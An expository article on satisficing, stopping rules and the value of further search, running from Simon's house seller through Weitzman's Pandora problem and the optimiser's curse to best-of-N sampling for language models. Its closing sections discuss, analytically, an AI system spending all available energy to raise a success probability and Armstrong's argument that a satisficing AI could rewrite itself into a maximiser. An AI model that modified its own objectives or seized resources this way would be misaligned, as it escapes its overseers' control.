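# Searching for a better policy after finding one that is good enough

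## Better than nothing, good enough and best

The search for a better policy after an agent has found a workable one is a topic in decision theory, game theory and psychology. The agent may be a person, an animal, a firm or a computer program. A policy is a rule that determines what the agent does in each situation it may face. The simplest case is a single choice, such as accepting an offer for a house. Once an agent has a policy that is better than doing nothing, it can keep that policy or look for another. Researchers study whether and how it keeps looking, when it stops, and whether stopping is reasonable. The answers depend largely on what the agent counts as success.

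Suppose an agent's possible policies have values spread evenly from 0 to 100. Doing nothing is also a policy, called the null policy, and its value of 0 is the baseline for comparing the others. After a short search, the agent has found a policy worth 40.

That policy, worth 40 points, is better than nothing. Whether it is good enough depends on the agent's aspiration level, which is the lowest value the agent counts as good enough. The policy is good enough for an agent with a level of 30 but not for one with a level of 60. The best available policy is worth 100 points, so the shortfall, the difference in value between the best available policy and the one the agent holds, is 60 points.

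No policy in the example is worse than doing nothing, which makes the agent's task easier. If the values ran from −100 to 100, half of all policies would do harm, and beating the null policy would be more of an achievement.

### Weak and strong optimisers

V(p) is the value of a policy p. A strong optimiser is an agent model that requires the chosen policy p to be the best available, so V(p) must be at least as large as V(q) for every available policy q. A weak optimiser is an agent model that requires the chosen policy only to pass a threshold. If the threshold is the null policy, which has value 0, V(p) must exceed 0. If the threshold is an aspiration level of 60, V(p) must be at least 60.

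Both definitions constrain which policy the agent ends up with, but not how it finds it. The best policy clears any threshold that some policy clears, so a weak optimiser might do anything a strong optimiser does. The weak model can also allow policies that clear the threshold without being the best. Suppose that the agent can already see all the policies and their values, so it has nothing to search for, and it picks at random among those that pass.

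| Requirement on the chosen policy | Lowest value it allows | Average value of a random pick | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better than the null policy | just above 0 | 50 | 50 |
| At or above an aspiration level of 60 | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| Best available | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Only the lowest value is guaranteed. The averages also assume that the agent picks at random. An agent that always took the most readily available policy could stay at 61 forever and still fit the weak model with a threshold of 60.

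It also seems odd to accept 80 on average when the agent knows it could get 100. Philosophers call this static satisficing and disagree about whether it can be rational. The original argument for thresholds, however, was about agents that cannot see all their options or cannot work out what the options are worth.

### Simon's case for a threshold

In 1955 the American social scientist Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, argued that economists assumed too much about what a rational agent can do. Their agent attaches a definite payoff to every possible outcome and ranks all the outcomes consistently. It knows what each action leads to, or at least the probabilities, and picks the action with the highest payoff. Simon saw a "complete lack of evidence" that people can or do carry out such computations in choices of any complexity. His evidence for his own account of how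 people choose was also thin. He spoke of casual empiricism and drew on common experience, and he left it to others to find out how often people choose in the way he described.

His main simplification was a payoff with only two values, 1 for a satisfactory outcome and 0 for an unsatisfactory one. The boundary between them can be either a psychologist's or an economist's. In psychology, he wrote, it would be the aspiration level, a term that Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, trace to a 1931 German work by Dembo. An economist would put the boundary at the price that leaves an owner indifferent between selling and not selling. Not selling means doing nothing, so the economist's boundary is the null policy, and the psychologist's is usually somewhere above it.

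Accepting a policy that is good enough saves the agent work. Simon compared this with linear programming, a method for planning under constraints. A planner with a fixed workforce and supply of steel can check fairly easily whether a plan stays within those limits, but finding the plan with the highest payoff takes further computation. If the planner asks only that the payoff exceed some amount, that becomes one more limit to check, and once a plan meets it, the planner need not find out whether a better one exists.

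In chess, eight moves by each player allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. A player looking for the best move would have to rate the final positions on a fine scale. Simon's player looks for a move that seems to lead to a clearly won position, checks the opponent's replies, and drops the move if one of them spoils the win. Simon needed fewer than 100 variations for each of two middle-game positions. This is a huge reduction, but the figure is a rough estimate from only two positions, and the method depends on there being enough clearly won positions within reach.

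When a policy's outcomes are uncertain, passing a threshold can mean several things. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1953), a draft for the RAND Corporation with the same title as the published paper, gives several versions of the rule with a constant k. The agent can demand that every possible outcome be worth at least k, that the expected value be at least k, or that the probability of an outcome below k stay under some small limit. The same policy can pass one version and fail another. For example, suppose k is 60 and a policy yields 100 four times in five and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is 80, so it passes the second version. It fails the first because it can yield 0, and it passes the third only if the agent tolerates a one-in-five chance of that outcome.

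Another reason to use thresholds has little to do with computing power. Options can't always be rated on a single scale, as they are on the 0-to-100 scale. Someone who compares two jobs by salary, climate and pleasantness of work may have no common unit for the three. If one job pays more and the other has a better climate, neither is the best until the person decides how much salary a good climate is worth. The person can still set an aspiration level for each attribute and consider a job satisfactory if it meets all of them. But the shortfall has no definite size, because there is no single best job to measure it from.

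### One option at a time

In Simon's account, people usually meet alternatives in sequence and take the first satisfactory one, meaning the first that meets their aspiration level. He later named this satisficing, a word that merges "satisfying" and "sufficing", according to Wall (2021). In *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing*, Wall breaks the idea into three parts for a computer model of managers, who examine options one after another, judge each against an aspiration level, and stop at the first that passes. The third part is a stopping rule, the condition under which an agent ends its search. Other stopping rules need no aspiration level. For example, an agent could examine exactly ten policies and keep the best.

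Suppose the agent in the 0-to-100 example draws policies at random, has an aspiration level of 60, and finds policies worth 12, 40 and 73. It rejects the first two and stops at 73, with a shortfall of 27 that it cannot detect. On average, an agent with this level needs two and a half looks and ends with 80. With a level of 90, it would need ten looks on average and end with 95. Whether the extra fifteen points are worth seven and a half more looks depends on the resources each look uses.

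Simon's fullest example is the sale of a house whose owner regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. By this standard, $16,000 and $25,000 are both satisfactory, yet any sensible owner would rather have $25,000. Simon replied to this objection that buyers come one after another, so the owner may have to answer one offer before he hears the next. He added that a two-valued payoff, which counts each price as either satisfactory or unsatisfactory, can be a fair approximation to a finer one if extra money matters much less once the price is high. Neither reply would justify taking the lower of two offers available at the same time, but Simon's owner takes the highest when several offers on the same day exceed his acceptance price.

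Where should the acceptance price come from? The appendix to the 1955 paper contains a derivation. On each day i the owner sets a price d(i) and sells if the best offer exceeds it; otherwise he keeps the house and sets a new price the next day. Let P(k) be the probability that he sells on day k if the house is still his, and let e(k) be the average he receives on that day, counting a day without a sale as zero. Simon differentiated the expected sale price with respect to each d(i), set the result to zero, and obtained a formula that in this notation reads:

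d(i) = e(i+1) + [1 − P(i+1)] e(i+2) + [1 − P(i+1)] [1 − P(i+2)] e(i+3) + …

The right-hand side is what the owner can expect to get if he refuses today and sets his later prices as well as possible. He should sell today if the best offer beats the value of waiting. (Economists treat this cut-off as a case of the reservation value, the value in hand at which one more look is worth exactly what it costs.)

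If there is a last day on which the owner must sell, he can work backwards from it. Put the offers on the 0-to-100 scale, with one offer a day for five days:

- On day five he takes whatever comes, which is worth 50 on average.
- On day four he should therefore refuse anything below 50. Half the offers clear that price and average 75; the other half send him on to day five and its 50. His prospects at the start of day four are worth 62.5.
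- So 62.5 is the acceptance price for day three. The same step gives about 69.5 for day two and 74.2 for day one.

This owner refuses an offer of 40 on each of the first four days and accepts it on the fifth because he has no days left. His tastes and the market haven't changed.

Simon doubted that ordinary sellers could calculate the best acceptance price, because doing so requires virtually complete information about the distribution of offers on every later day. His ordinary seller assumes he can certainly sell at some price eventually. He sets a high acceptance price at first, watches the offers, and adjusts the price up or down until an offer meets it, without calculating any probabilities. Simon did not show how much less money this seller makes than one who calculates, and the amount would depend on the market.

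A second paper, published in 1956, applied the idea to an animal instead of a house owner. Lejarraga and Hertwig (2016), in *How the threat of losses makes people explore more than the promise*, describe the model as a toy organism with a single goal, to eat, and a limited capacity to store energy. It moves over a plane dotted with heaps of food, or through a maze of branching paths. It explores while its energy is below the level it needs to survive, and rests once it has eaten enough to exceed that level. Felin, Koenderink and Krueger (2016), in *Rationality, perception, and the all-seeing eye*, add that the organism sees only a circle of ground around itself and explores at random at first.

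The house owner sells once and is finished, whereas the organism gets hungry again and has to resume its search. It does not look for anything better than it had before, because a richer heap of food elsewhere is of no use to it while it is fed. An agent that searches again is therefore not necessarily trying to improve on its policy.

### After the search has succeeded

Simon's models largely leave open what an agent does when it has a satisfactory policy but could still look further. He wrote that an agent whose search succeeds is certain that more information could not improve its choice. That is true when the only payoffs are 1 and 0, since nothing beats a 1. It is also true of his chess player, who finds a forced mate and does not worry about whether another move also forces mate. It is false of an owner who would prefer $25,000 to $16,000. For agents with finer preferences, Simon claimed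 only that they need not check for something better, provided that they have set the required payoff "reasonably". This permits agents to stop, but it does not show that they do, and it gives them no reason to ignore a further option that they could inspect for nothing.

Simon thought that, over repeated choices, an agent's aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find, which would make a contented agent search again. He also thought that in some organisms the set of options under consideration narrows in the same circumstances, which would keep a contented agent from finding anything new. Which adjustment dominates, he thought, depends on the organism. One could speak of an optimal degree of persistence if the agent knew how much effort it takes to discover alternatives, but Simon's central argument was that the agent generally does not know this.

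Simon mentioned in passing that an agent may select an alternative to experience its consequences, so that part of the payoff is information, but he did not build this into the model. The idea is close to what later writers call exploration, which means trying a policy to learn its value when another policy currently looks better.

Many computer models of firms use hill climbing, a rule under which no policy stays good enough for long. An agent changes one or a few features of its current policy and keeps the change if the result is better. Wall describes this as an aspiration level of any improvement greater than zero. An agent that holds a policy worth 40 accepts one worth 41, and then looks for one worth more than 41. At each step the agent requires only that a new policy be better than its current one, just as a weak optimiser requires only that a policy be better than the null policy.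 A long run of such steps can still reach 100 if every policy on the way has a better neighbour. If the agent reaches a policy with no better neighbour, it stays there, even if there are better policies further away.

### Why a choice does not reveal the rule behind it

Suppose an observer learns only that an agent has settled on a policy worth 85. A strong optimiser would do that if no available policy was better. A satisficer with an aspiration level of 60 would do it on finding the policy. The calculating house owner would accept 85 on any of his five days, though he uses a threshold only to maximise the expected price. An agent content with anything above 0 might have found the policy by luck.

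Observing more of an agent's choices does not always reveal how it chooses. Suppose one agent sees every policy and picks at random among those worth 60 or more, while another examines policies in random order and takes the first worth 60 or more. Both agents' choices spread evenly between 60 and 100 and average 80. An observer with a thousand choices from each agent could not tell them apart, although the first kept turning down better policies that it could see and the second stopped before seeing any.

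Some economists would answer that the difference does not matter. Artinger and colleagues contrast Simon with Milton Friedman, who held in 1953 that a theory's assumptions need only yield sufficiently accurate predictions. On that view, an economist may treat people as if they maximised, however they actually decide. Simon wanted a model of the decision process itself. Friedman's position works well enough for predicting which of several familiar options somebody takes, but less well for predicting whether they will search further. Suppose an agent with a policy worth 85 learns that it can inspect an untried policy at almost no cost. An agent that weighs costs against gains will inspect it, while a satisficer with an aspiration level of 60 has no reason to, even though the two may have made identical choices until then.

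A choice can be evidence against strong optimisation, as when an agent takes 40 although it could have had 100. To draw that conclusion, the observer must know that the better policy was available, that the agent had noticed it, and that the agent itself valued it more. Felin and colleagues make this objection to Simon, arguing that anyone who calls a choice bounded is assuming a scientist who already sees all the options and knows which is best. The objection is strong wherever somebody claims to have measured a shortfall outside the laboratory. It is weaker in an experiment, where the experimenter made the options and set the payoffs, though even there a participant may care about something other than the payoff. It matters little for the threshold rule itself, since an owner can compare an offer with $15,000 without anyone knowing the highest price the house could have fetched.

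Observers who want to identify the rule therefore need a record of which options the agent examined and in what order, which it passed over, and whether it kept looking after one met the threshold. Even an observer who is sure that the agent satisfices needs to know the order to predict which of several good enough options it will choose. Simon conceded that he could not predict which of several forced mates a chess player would choose, because he had no theory of the order in which players examine their moves.

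## When another look is worth its cost

Simon's ordinary house seller finds his acceptance price by trial and adjustment. An agent that knows how values are spread and how many points each look deducts can calculate the best threshold instead. In the 0-to-100 example, suppose that each look deducts 2 points. The agent already has the policy worth 40, can look as often as it likes, and has recall, meaning it can go back to any policy it found earlier.

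The next policy has a 0.6 probability of being worth more than the current one, which is worth 40 points. If it is worth more, it will be worth 70 on average, an improvement of 30. Otherwise, the agent keeps its current policy. One more look therefore has an expected improvement of 0.6 × 30 = 18 points and costs 2 points, so the agent should look again.

In general, let v be the value in hand, X the unknown value of the next policy and c the cost of a look. Another look pays if

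E[max(X − v, 0)] > c

where E stands for the average over the possible values of X. A worse policy counts as an improvement of zero because the agent doesn't have to take it. With values spread evenly from 0 to 100, the left-hand side equals (100 − v)²/200, which falls from 18 at v = 40 to 2 at v = 80. The gain then equals the cost, so 80 is the reservation value. The agent should keep looking while it holds less than that and stop once it holds more.

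With recall, an agent needs to consider only one look at a time. The value in hand never falls, so the expected improvement from another look can't grow. If a look isn't worth the points it takes now, no later look will be either. Points already used don't appear in the formula, so an agent whose best value is still 40 after ten looks has the same reason to continue as it had after the first.

Continuing the search is worth more than the next look alone. An agent that searches until it finds a policy worth at least 80 takes five looks on average and ends with an average of 90. Subtracting 10 points for the looks leaves 80. An agent that settles for 40 therefore gives up 40 points, although a single further look would have gained it only 16 on average, after the same kind of deduction.

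A higher cost lowers the reservation value, which is 90 when a look costs half a point, 60 when it costs 8 and 40 when it costs 18. Taking anything better than the null policy is the best rule only when a look costs 50, and then even the first look only breaks even. *A simple satisficing model* (Sandorf, Campbell and Chorus, 2022) describes a similar result by the economist Charles Manski about the cost of working out one's own preferences. People take the first option they meet if that cost is prohibitive, satisfice if it is moderate and optimise if it is close to zero.

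Another look is also worth more when the agent will use the policy many times. If the agent finishes searching and then uses the policy T times, each point of improvement counts T times, and the reservation value becomes 100 − 20/√T. That is 90 for four uses and 98 for a hundred, so a result that is good enough for a single choice may not be good enough for a routine.

### What a wrong threshold costs

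Few agents know the spread of values exactly, so it helps to know how much they lose by stopping at the wrong level. The table gives the average result for each of several fixed thresholds when a look costs 2.

| Threshold | Average number of looks | Average value found | Average search cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50 | 2 | 48 |
| 60 | 2.5 | 80 | 5 | 75 |
| 80 | 5 | 90 | 10 | 80 |
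| 90 | 10 | 95 | 20 | 75 |
| 95 | 20 | 97.5 | 40 | 57.5 |

An agent that accepts the first policy better than nothing loses 32 of the 80 points it could have had. Including harmful policies doesn't change the loss much. If values ranged from −100 to 100, the same rule would net 46 points, while the best threshold would net about 72.

A roughly right threshold does almost as well as the best one. Thresholds from 70 to 85 net at least 78, and thresholds of 60 and 90 each lose only 5 points. This is a good argument for Simon's seller, who needs only an approximate reservation value.

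Setting the threshold too high is more dangerous, however. At a threshold of 99, the agent needs a hundred looks on average and ends up about 100 points worse off than if it had done nothing. If the best policy were worth only 85, an agent with a threshold of 90 would never stop. An agent that is unsure how much the best policy is worth should set its threshold a little low, or lower it if the search goes on for a long time.

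### Fixed samples and sequential search

In *The Economics of Information* (1961), Stigler had shoppers decide in advance how many prices to collect. *Baye Morgan Scholten (2006)* (2010), a set of online notes on an article about price dispersion, describes the shopper as committing to n searches and then buying from the cheapest firm. In the 0-to-100 example, the best of n policies is worth 100n/(n + 1) on average. The second look adds 16.7 points and the sixth adds 2.4, but the seventh adds 1.8, which is less than it costs. The agent should therefore plan six looks, which net 73.7 points on average.

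An agent that decides after each look nets 80, because it can stop early when it is lucky and go on when it isn't. A fixed sample would need nine looks instead of five to reach the same average value of 90. But a fixed sample can be better when replies are slow. A firm that must wait a month for each quote may prefer to ask six suppliers at once.

The economist John McCall applied the sequential approach to job search in 1970. In models of this type a worker receives one wage offer at a time and accepts the first that reaches a reservation wage. Heckman (2021), in *Gittins Index Excerpt*, a set of lecture slides, derives the reservation wage R from an equation that can be rearranged as

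c + (1 − β)R = β E[max(X − R, 0)]

Here β is the present value of one point received one period later. The left-hand side is the full cost of waiting, which is the search cost plus the loss from getting R one period late. If β is 1, the equation is the same as the one for the agent with 40 in hand. If the delay from each look reduces a policy's value by 1 percent, the reservation value in the example falls from 80 to about 76, and if it reduces it by 5 percent, the reservation value falls to 66.5. An impatient agent can therefore be right to accept a worse policy even when the search cost is low.

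### Options that differ in cost and spread

An agent usually has several places to look, which differ in search cost and likely reward. In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, Weitzman (1979) described this as a problem for Pandora, who faces several closed boxes. Each box has its own opening cost, delay and known distribution of rewards. She can open them in any order, stop whenever she likes, and keep the best reward she has found.

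Weitzman proved that the searcher needs just one number for each box, its reservation value, which depends only on that box. The searcher opens the box with the highest reservation value first and stops when the best reward so far exceeds the reservation value of every closed box.

It can be best to start with the option that is worth less on its own. In Weitzman's example, a company wants a cheaper production process and can develop two technologies, of which it would use only one. Alpha costs 15, takes one period, and saves 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods, and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. The interest rate is 10 percent per period. Alpha on its own is worth 55.5 and omega only 19.7, yet the company should develop omega first because Weitzman's formula gives it a higher reservation value, about 58 compared with about 56 for alpha.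 The company can still develop alpha if omega fails, and it avoids paying for alpha if omega succeeds.

How bad a source's poor results are doesn't affect its place in the search order, as long as the agent can reject them, because a reservation value depends only on how far rewards might rise above it. Suppose the values of policies are spread evenly from 60 to 80 in one source and from 0 to 100 in another. The agent can look once at each, and each look subtracts 2 points. The narrow source has the higher average, 70 against 50, but the wide one has the higher reservation value, 80 against 71. The agent should look at the wide source first and stop if it finds more than 71. If it began with the narrow source, it would always need both looks, because nothing there exceeds 80.

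For an agent with a workable policy, this favours long shots. If one fails, the agent can still use the policy it has, and it loses only the resources used in looking. But the right order may matter very little. The company's plan is worth 56.3 if it starts with omega and 55.9 if it starts with alpha, and in the two-source example the better order gains half a point.

Weitzman's rule also requires Pandora to open a box before taking it. Doval attributes the rule's simplicity to this assumption and studies agents who can take a box unopened. Such an agent also needs a backup price, the value in hand at which it is indifferent between taking a box unopened and inspecting it first. *Pandora's AI Model Routing Box* (Fisch, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) uses both numbers. For the narrow source above, the backup price is about 69. If the wide source has given the agent less than 69, it should take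 the narrow source's policy without looking. It should inspect the narrow source only if it holds between 69 and 71, where the result might change its choice. Fisch and colleagues cite a proof that finding the best strategy for many boxes is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly.

### Without recall, with a deadline, or with an unknown spread

Recall, the ability to return to an earlier policy, makes no difference when an agent has an unlimited supply of options that look identical before it examines them. An agent that rejects everything below 80 would never want to go back to a policy it has rejected. Recall becomes valuable when the agent may run out of looks.

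Suppose the agent starts with nothing and can make at most five looks, at 2 points each. With recall, it keeps its threshold at 80 throughout and takes the best of the five if none reaches 80, which nets 75.6 points on average. Without recall, it is like Simon's house owner with a last day to sell, and its best threshold falls from about 70 on the first look to 48 on the fourth. It then nets 72.2 points on average, so being able to go back is worth about 3.4 points.

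Deadlines make the search harder to plan when the options differ. The company in Weitzman's example should start with omega if it can develop both technologies, but choose alpha if it can develop only one. Weitzman's rule does not determine which options to explore when there isn't time for all of them.

When individual boxes can expire, a long shot is a good first choice only if the fallback will still be available afterward. *A 1/2-Approximation for Pandora's Problem with Deadlines* (2026) gives a case in which Weitzman's order does arbitrarily badly. The same problem arises when one box certainly contains 50 but disappears after the first round, while another contains 100 with probability 0.02 and stays. Each costs 1 to open. Their reservation values are 49 and 50, so an agent following Weitzman's rule opens the long shot first, and the safe box disappears before the agent can open it.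 The agent nets 1 on average, instead of the 49 it would get from opening the safe box first.

An agent that doesn't know the spread of values has to learn it from the same looks it uses to search. Suppose all the policies come from one of two fields, a poor one with values spread evenly from 0 to 50 and a rich one with values spread evenly from 50 to 100. If the agent's first look finds 45, it knows it is in the poor field, where the reservation value is about 36, so it stops. If it finds 55, it knows it is in the rich field, where the reservation value is about 86, so it goes on. Both choices are right, but an agent with a single aspiration level could not make both, because if it accepted 45 it would also accept 55.

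Weitzman assumed that opening one box gives no information about the others. Without that assumption, he thought, it would probably be better to start with boxes whose contents are informative about the rest, but he saw no simple rule for doing so except in the most elementary cases. (Learning about one option by using it again and again is a different problem, the bandit problem.)

His model also omits what an agent earns from a working policy while it searches for a better one. Pandora collects her reward only when she stops, whereas a worker looking for a better job keeps earning. Weitzman could represent the present job as a fallback reward, but he also noted that if a project pays something during the search, it may be best to start with a cheap, safe and modest one, even though the agent is unlikely to keep it. Adopting the first workable policy can therefore be a sensible way to start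 a long search.

### The optimiser's curse

In all these examples, a look reveals a policy's exact value. More often, the agent gets an estimate with some error. Suppose ten policies are all worth 50, and the agent's estimates are correct on average but have a standard error of 10. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 65 on average, so an agent that chooses the policy with that estimate will expect about 65 and get 50.

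Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their example, which the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes, three options are all worth 0, the estimates have a standard deviation of 1, and the highest estimate averages 0.85. Each estimate is unbiased on its own, but choosing the highest introduces bias because that estimate is likely to have a large positive error.

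An agent with a well-tested policy should be especially careful. Suppose it knows from long use that its policy is worth 60, and it compares that policy with ten untried ones that are each worth 50, again estimating each value with a standard error of 10. About four times in five, at least one of the ten will appear to be worth more than 60, and the agent will switch and lose 10 points.

Whether the curse is a reason to stop searching depends on how much the policies' true values differ. If they are all worth 50, there is no better policy to find, and further looks only raise the highest estimate. With a hundred policies, that estimate averages about 75, but after a hundred looks the agent still has a policy worth 50.

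Suppose instead that true values vary around 50 with a standard deviation of 10, the same size as the error. The highest of ten estimates now averages about 72, and the policy with that estimate is worth about 61 on average. The agent gets 11 points less than it expected, but the search was still worthwhile because the agent gets 11 points more than it would have by choosing at random.

Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian correction, which they described as "disciplined skepticism". It moves each estimate towards the average of the group:

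corrected value = 50 + w × (estimate − 50), where w = s²/(s² + e²)

Here s is the standard deviation of the true values and e is that of the errors. In the example both are 10, so w is one half, and an estimate of 72 becomes 61. The correction is stronger when the policies' true values differ less. Smith and Winkler (2007) replaced some of their simulation figures in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, but they still found that disappointment shrinks as the true values lie further apart.

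If all the errors are the same size, the correction doesn't change the ranking, so the agent picks the same policy from the group. But the correction can still change whether the agent keeps searching. Suppose it already has a policy known to be worth 50. Based on uncorrected estimates, it would expect another look to yield an improvement of 5.6 points, but the correct figure is 2.8. If a look costs 3 points, the agent should stop, although the uncorrected estimates would lead it to continue.

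Correcting the estimates can change the ranking of policies when some estimates are more reliable than others. With the same spread of true values, a policy estimated at 80 with a standard error of 20 has a corrected value of 56, while one estimated at 65 with a standard error of 5 has a corrected value of 62. The agent should therefore choose the second policy.

Correcting the estimates is therefore enough when the agent knows roughly how much the policies differ and how large its errors are. If it doesn't know this, it can test the leading policy again. The new result doesn't have the same upward bias because it wasn't used to select the policy.

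### When the agent measures the wrong thing

Random errors make an agent expect too much from the policy it picks, but that policy is still no worse on average than one picked at random. Systematic errors can do more harm. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth studies agents that maximise a proxy, a simplified measure that leaves out some of what they care about. For example, a university department that wants good research may count publications and end up with many variations of the same paper.

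Neth's simplest case has two valuable features, happiness x and beauty y, and the true value is x + y. Resources limit the agent to combinations for which 2^x + 2^y is at most 20. The best it can do is about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. If the agent maximises happiness alone because beauty is hard to measure, it ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty.

Whether this is worse than doing nothing depends on where the agent starts. An agent that starts with 2 of each rises from a total of 4 to 4.25, while one that starts with 3 of each falls from 6 to 4.25. If the second agent uses its spare resources for happiness before it sacrifices any beauty, its total climbs to almost 6.6 before declining.

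The general result comes from a 2020 model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, on which Neth builds. If increasing any feature takes more resources, an agent that fully maximises its proxy drives every feature the proxy omits to its lowest possible level. If an omitted feature were above that level, the agent could reduce it and use the freed resources to raise the proxy further. Neth adds that this leaves the agent worse off than at the start if some omitted feature starts above its minimum and every state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting state.

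Even if searching uses no resources, an agent with a faulty measure may do better by stopping at an option that scores well than by going on to the one that scores highest. Neth discusses a similar remedy, maximising the proxy measure until things get worse, then stopping to look for a better proxy. This requires at least a rough sense of whether true value is rising or falling, which Neth admits is hard to get when important features can't be measured or the damage appears late.

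The argument covers only the end of the process, so it doesn't establish how soon the harm begins. It also assumes that the agent can sacrifice the omitted features until they reach their minimum. If the agent can't, or if that minimum is tolerable, maximising the proxy may still be better than doing nothing, as it is for the agent that starts with 2 of each.

### Stopping rules for trained AI systems

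Engineers face the same choice when they use a language model, a program trained to produce text, because it can give many different answers to one prompt. A common method is best-of-N sampling, in which the model generates N answers, a second program called a reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. This is Stigler's fixed sample. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) describes the familiar trade-off in which each additional answer takes computing time but raises the expected score by less than the one before.

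Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, replaced the fixed number of answers with a version of Weitzman's rule. Nobody knows in advance how the scores for a new prompt are spread, so their program first generates a minimum number of answers and uses those above the median to estimate how good the best answers might be. It then calculates a deliberately optimistic reservation value from this estimate and stops when the best answer so far scores above that value. The optimism makes the program less likely to stop too early when the first few answers happen to be poor.

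They tested the method on 200 prompts with four language models and two reward models. At demanding quality targets, it matched the average quality of best-of-N with 15 to 35 percent fewer answers. When both methods used the same average number of answers, it found the higher-scoring answer in more than 54 percent of comparisons at most cost settings, counting ties as half. This advantage is modest, and the models were small, with seven to nine billion parameters. The reward model is also a proxy for usefulness to people, so the savings at a given score may differ from the savings at a given level of usefulness.

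One version of the program lets the user set a target, such as an answer nearly as good as the top 1 percent. Kalayci and colleagues recommend this version when users know what is good enough but can't say how much further improvement is worth. This is satisficing with an aspiration level that adjusts to the prompt.

Fisch and colleagues applied Weitzman's rule to choosing which of several models should answer a question. Their program starts with a quick estimate of how well each model will do and can use more computation to get a better one, for instance by reading the first 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of a model's reasoning. They added the loss from choosing the wrong model to a penalty for the computation used on estimates. On mathematics problems, where a correct answer counts as 1, the total was 0.105 with the rule, 0.117 with quick estimates only and 0.128 when the program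 always got the better ones.

Most of this gain came from knowing how much to inspect. A simpler method that obtained the same number of better estimates, but used them for choices between closely matched options, did equally well on mathematics and only slightly worse in two other settings. Assigning the estimates at random raised the total on mathematics to 0.175.

Large improvements are sometimes available even without a clever stopping rule. In *Breaking the Performance Ceiling in Reinforcement Learning requires Inference Strategies*, Chalumeau, Rajaonarivonivelomanantsoa and colleagues (2025) studied systems that learn by trial and error to coordinate several agents. They trained policies until these stopped improving, then allowed 30 seconds of search on each new problem instead of a single attempt. Over 17 tasks, the results were on average 45 percent better than those of the best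 previous systems, with gains ranging from 9.5 to 126 percent. They had chosen difficult tasks with plenty of room for improvement, and the search could score every attempt, which isn't possible in many real problems. When it is possible, a policy that has stopped improving in training can still be far from the best solution, and half a minute of search to get closer is worthwhile.

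## What a weak optimiser does above its threshold

An agent can set its threshold based on the resources that searching takes, but a threshold only separates acceptable policies from unacceptable ones. The weak model doesn't specify which acceptable policy the agent takes, so anyone who wants to predict or design such an agent has to add a rule for choosing among them.

The agent could take the first acceptable policy it finds, as Simon's house owner does, or pick at random among all the acceptable ones. It could maximise a capped value, which counts any outcome above the threshold as equal to the threshold. Or it could maximise the probability that the outcome reaches the threshold.

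If every policy has a certain value, the last two rules don't separate the acceptable policies at all. With a threshold of 60, a policy worth 60 and one worth 95 both have a capped value of 60, and both are sure to pass. The rules differ once outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the agent accepts any policy with an expected value of at least 60 and comes across these four in order:

| Policy | Possible outcomes | Expected value | Expected capped value | Probability of 60 or more |
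|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 with probability 0.65, otherwise 0 | 65 | 39 | 0.65 |
| B | 56 or 84, equally likely | 70 | 58 | 0.5 |
| C | 70 with probability 0.9, otherwise 0 | 63 | 54 | 0.9 |
| D | 100 with probability 0.8, otherwise 0 | 80 | 48 | 0.8 |

All four policies are acceptable. An agent that takes the first one chooses A, an agent that maximises capped value chooses B, and an agent that maximises the probability of passing chooses C. A strong optimiser chooses D. An agent that picks at random gets 69.5 on average.

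Policy B does well under a cap because it never yields less than 56. It is the least likely to pass, missing the threshold half the time, but only by 4 points. Policy C rarely misses, but when it does, the agent gets nothing. So it isn't obvious whether using a cap or using the probability of passing is the more cautious rule.

An agent that maximises the average of Simon's two-valued payoff chooses policy C, because the average of a payoff that is either 1 or 0 is the probability of getting 1. The agent is therefore a strong optimiser of a different quantity, namely that probability.

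The rules also differ in how much effort they require. The agent that takes A stops after one look. An agent that maximises the probability of passing has a reason to continue until it is certain of passing. *Mild optimization*, an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, gives the example of an AI system whose payoff is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. The system prefers a plan that succeeds with probability 0.9999 to one with probability 0.999. If spending more energy always raises the probability a little, it will spend all the energy it can get.

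Taking the first acceptable policy avoids this, but if no policy is acceptable, the search never settles on one. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) reports this behaviour in one learning program.

### Armstrong's argument that satisficers become maximisers

In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong (2011) argued that a satisficer is not a safe design for a powerful AI system, although it might look like one because it has no reason to maximise value. His satisficer is satisfied once its expected value reaches a target. If the target is nine paperclips, it can stop when it is 90 percent sure of having made ten. An agent that maximised a capped value would go on counting its paperclips to be certain.

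His argument can be set out in five steps:

1. The satisficer accepts any action that brings its expected value up to the target.
2. It is able to rewrite its own program, so turning itself into a maximiser is one of its possible actions.
3. A maximiser produces at least as much expected value as an otherwise identical satisficer, because it always takes the decision with the highest expected value and the satisficer sometimes doesn't.
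4. If the satisficer has a strategy that reaches the target, it can therefore also reach the target by becoming a maximiser and leaving the strategy to its new self.
5. If the strategy is complicated and the rewriting is simple, becoming a maximiser is the easier route.

Armstrong concluded that, unless designers manage to rule out this route, they should assume that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers.

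He allowed one exception to the third step, for cases where other agents penalise maximisers. A commenter on the post suggested that a satisficer might prefer modest demands because trying to take over the world would provoke opposition. Apart from such cases, the third step is close to true by definition, as long as value means the agent's own measure of value. The first four steps show only that a satisficer would accept becoming a maximiser. The claim that it *wants* to become one depends on the fifth step, which assumes that it prefers easy routes, and that preference isn't part of the definition of a satisficer.

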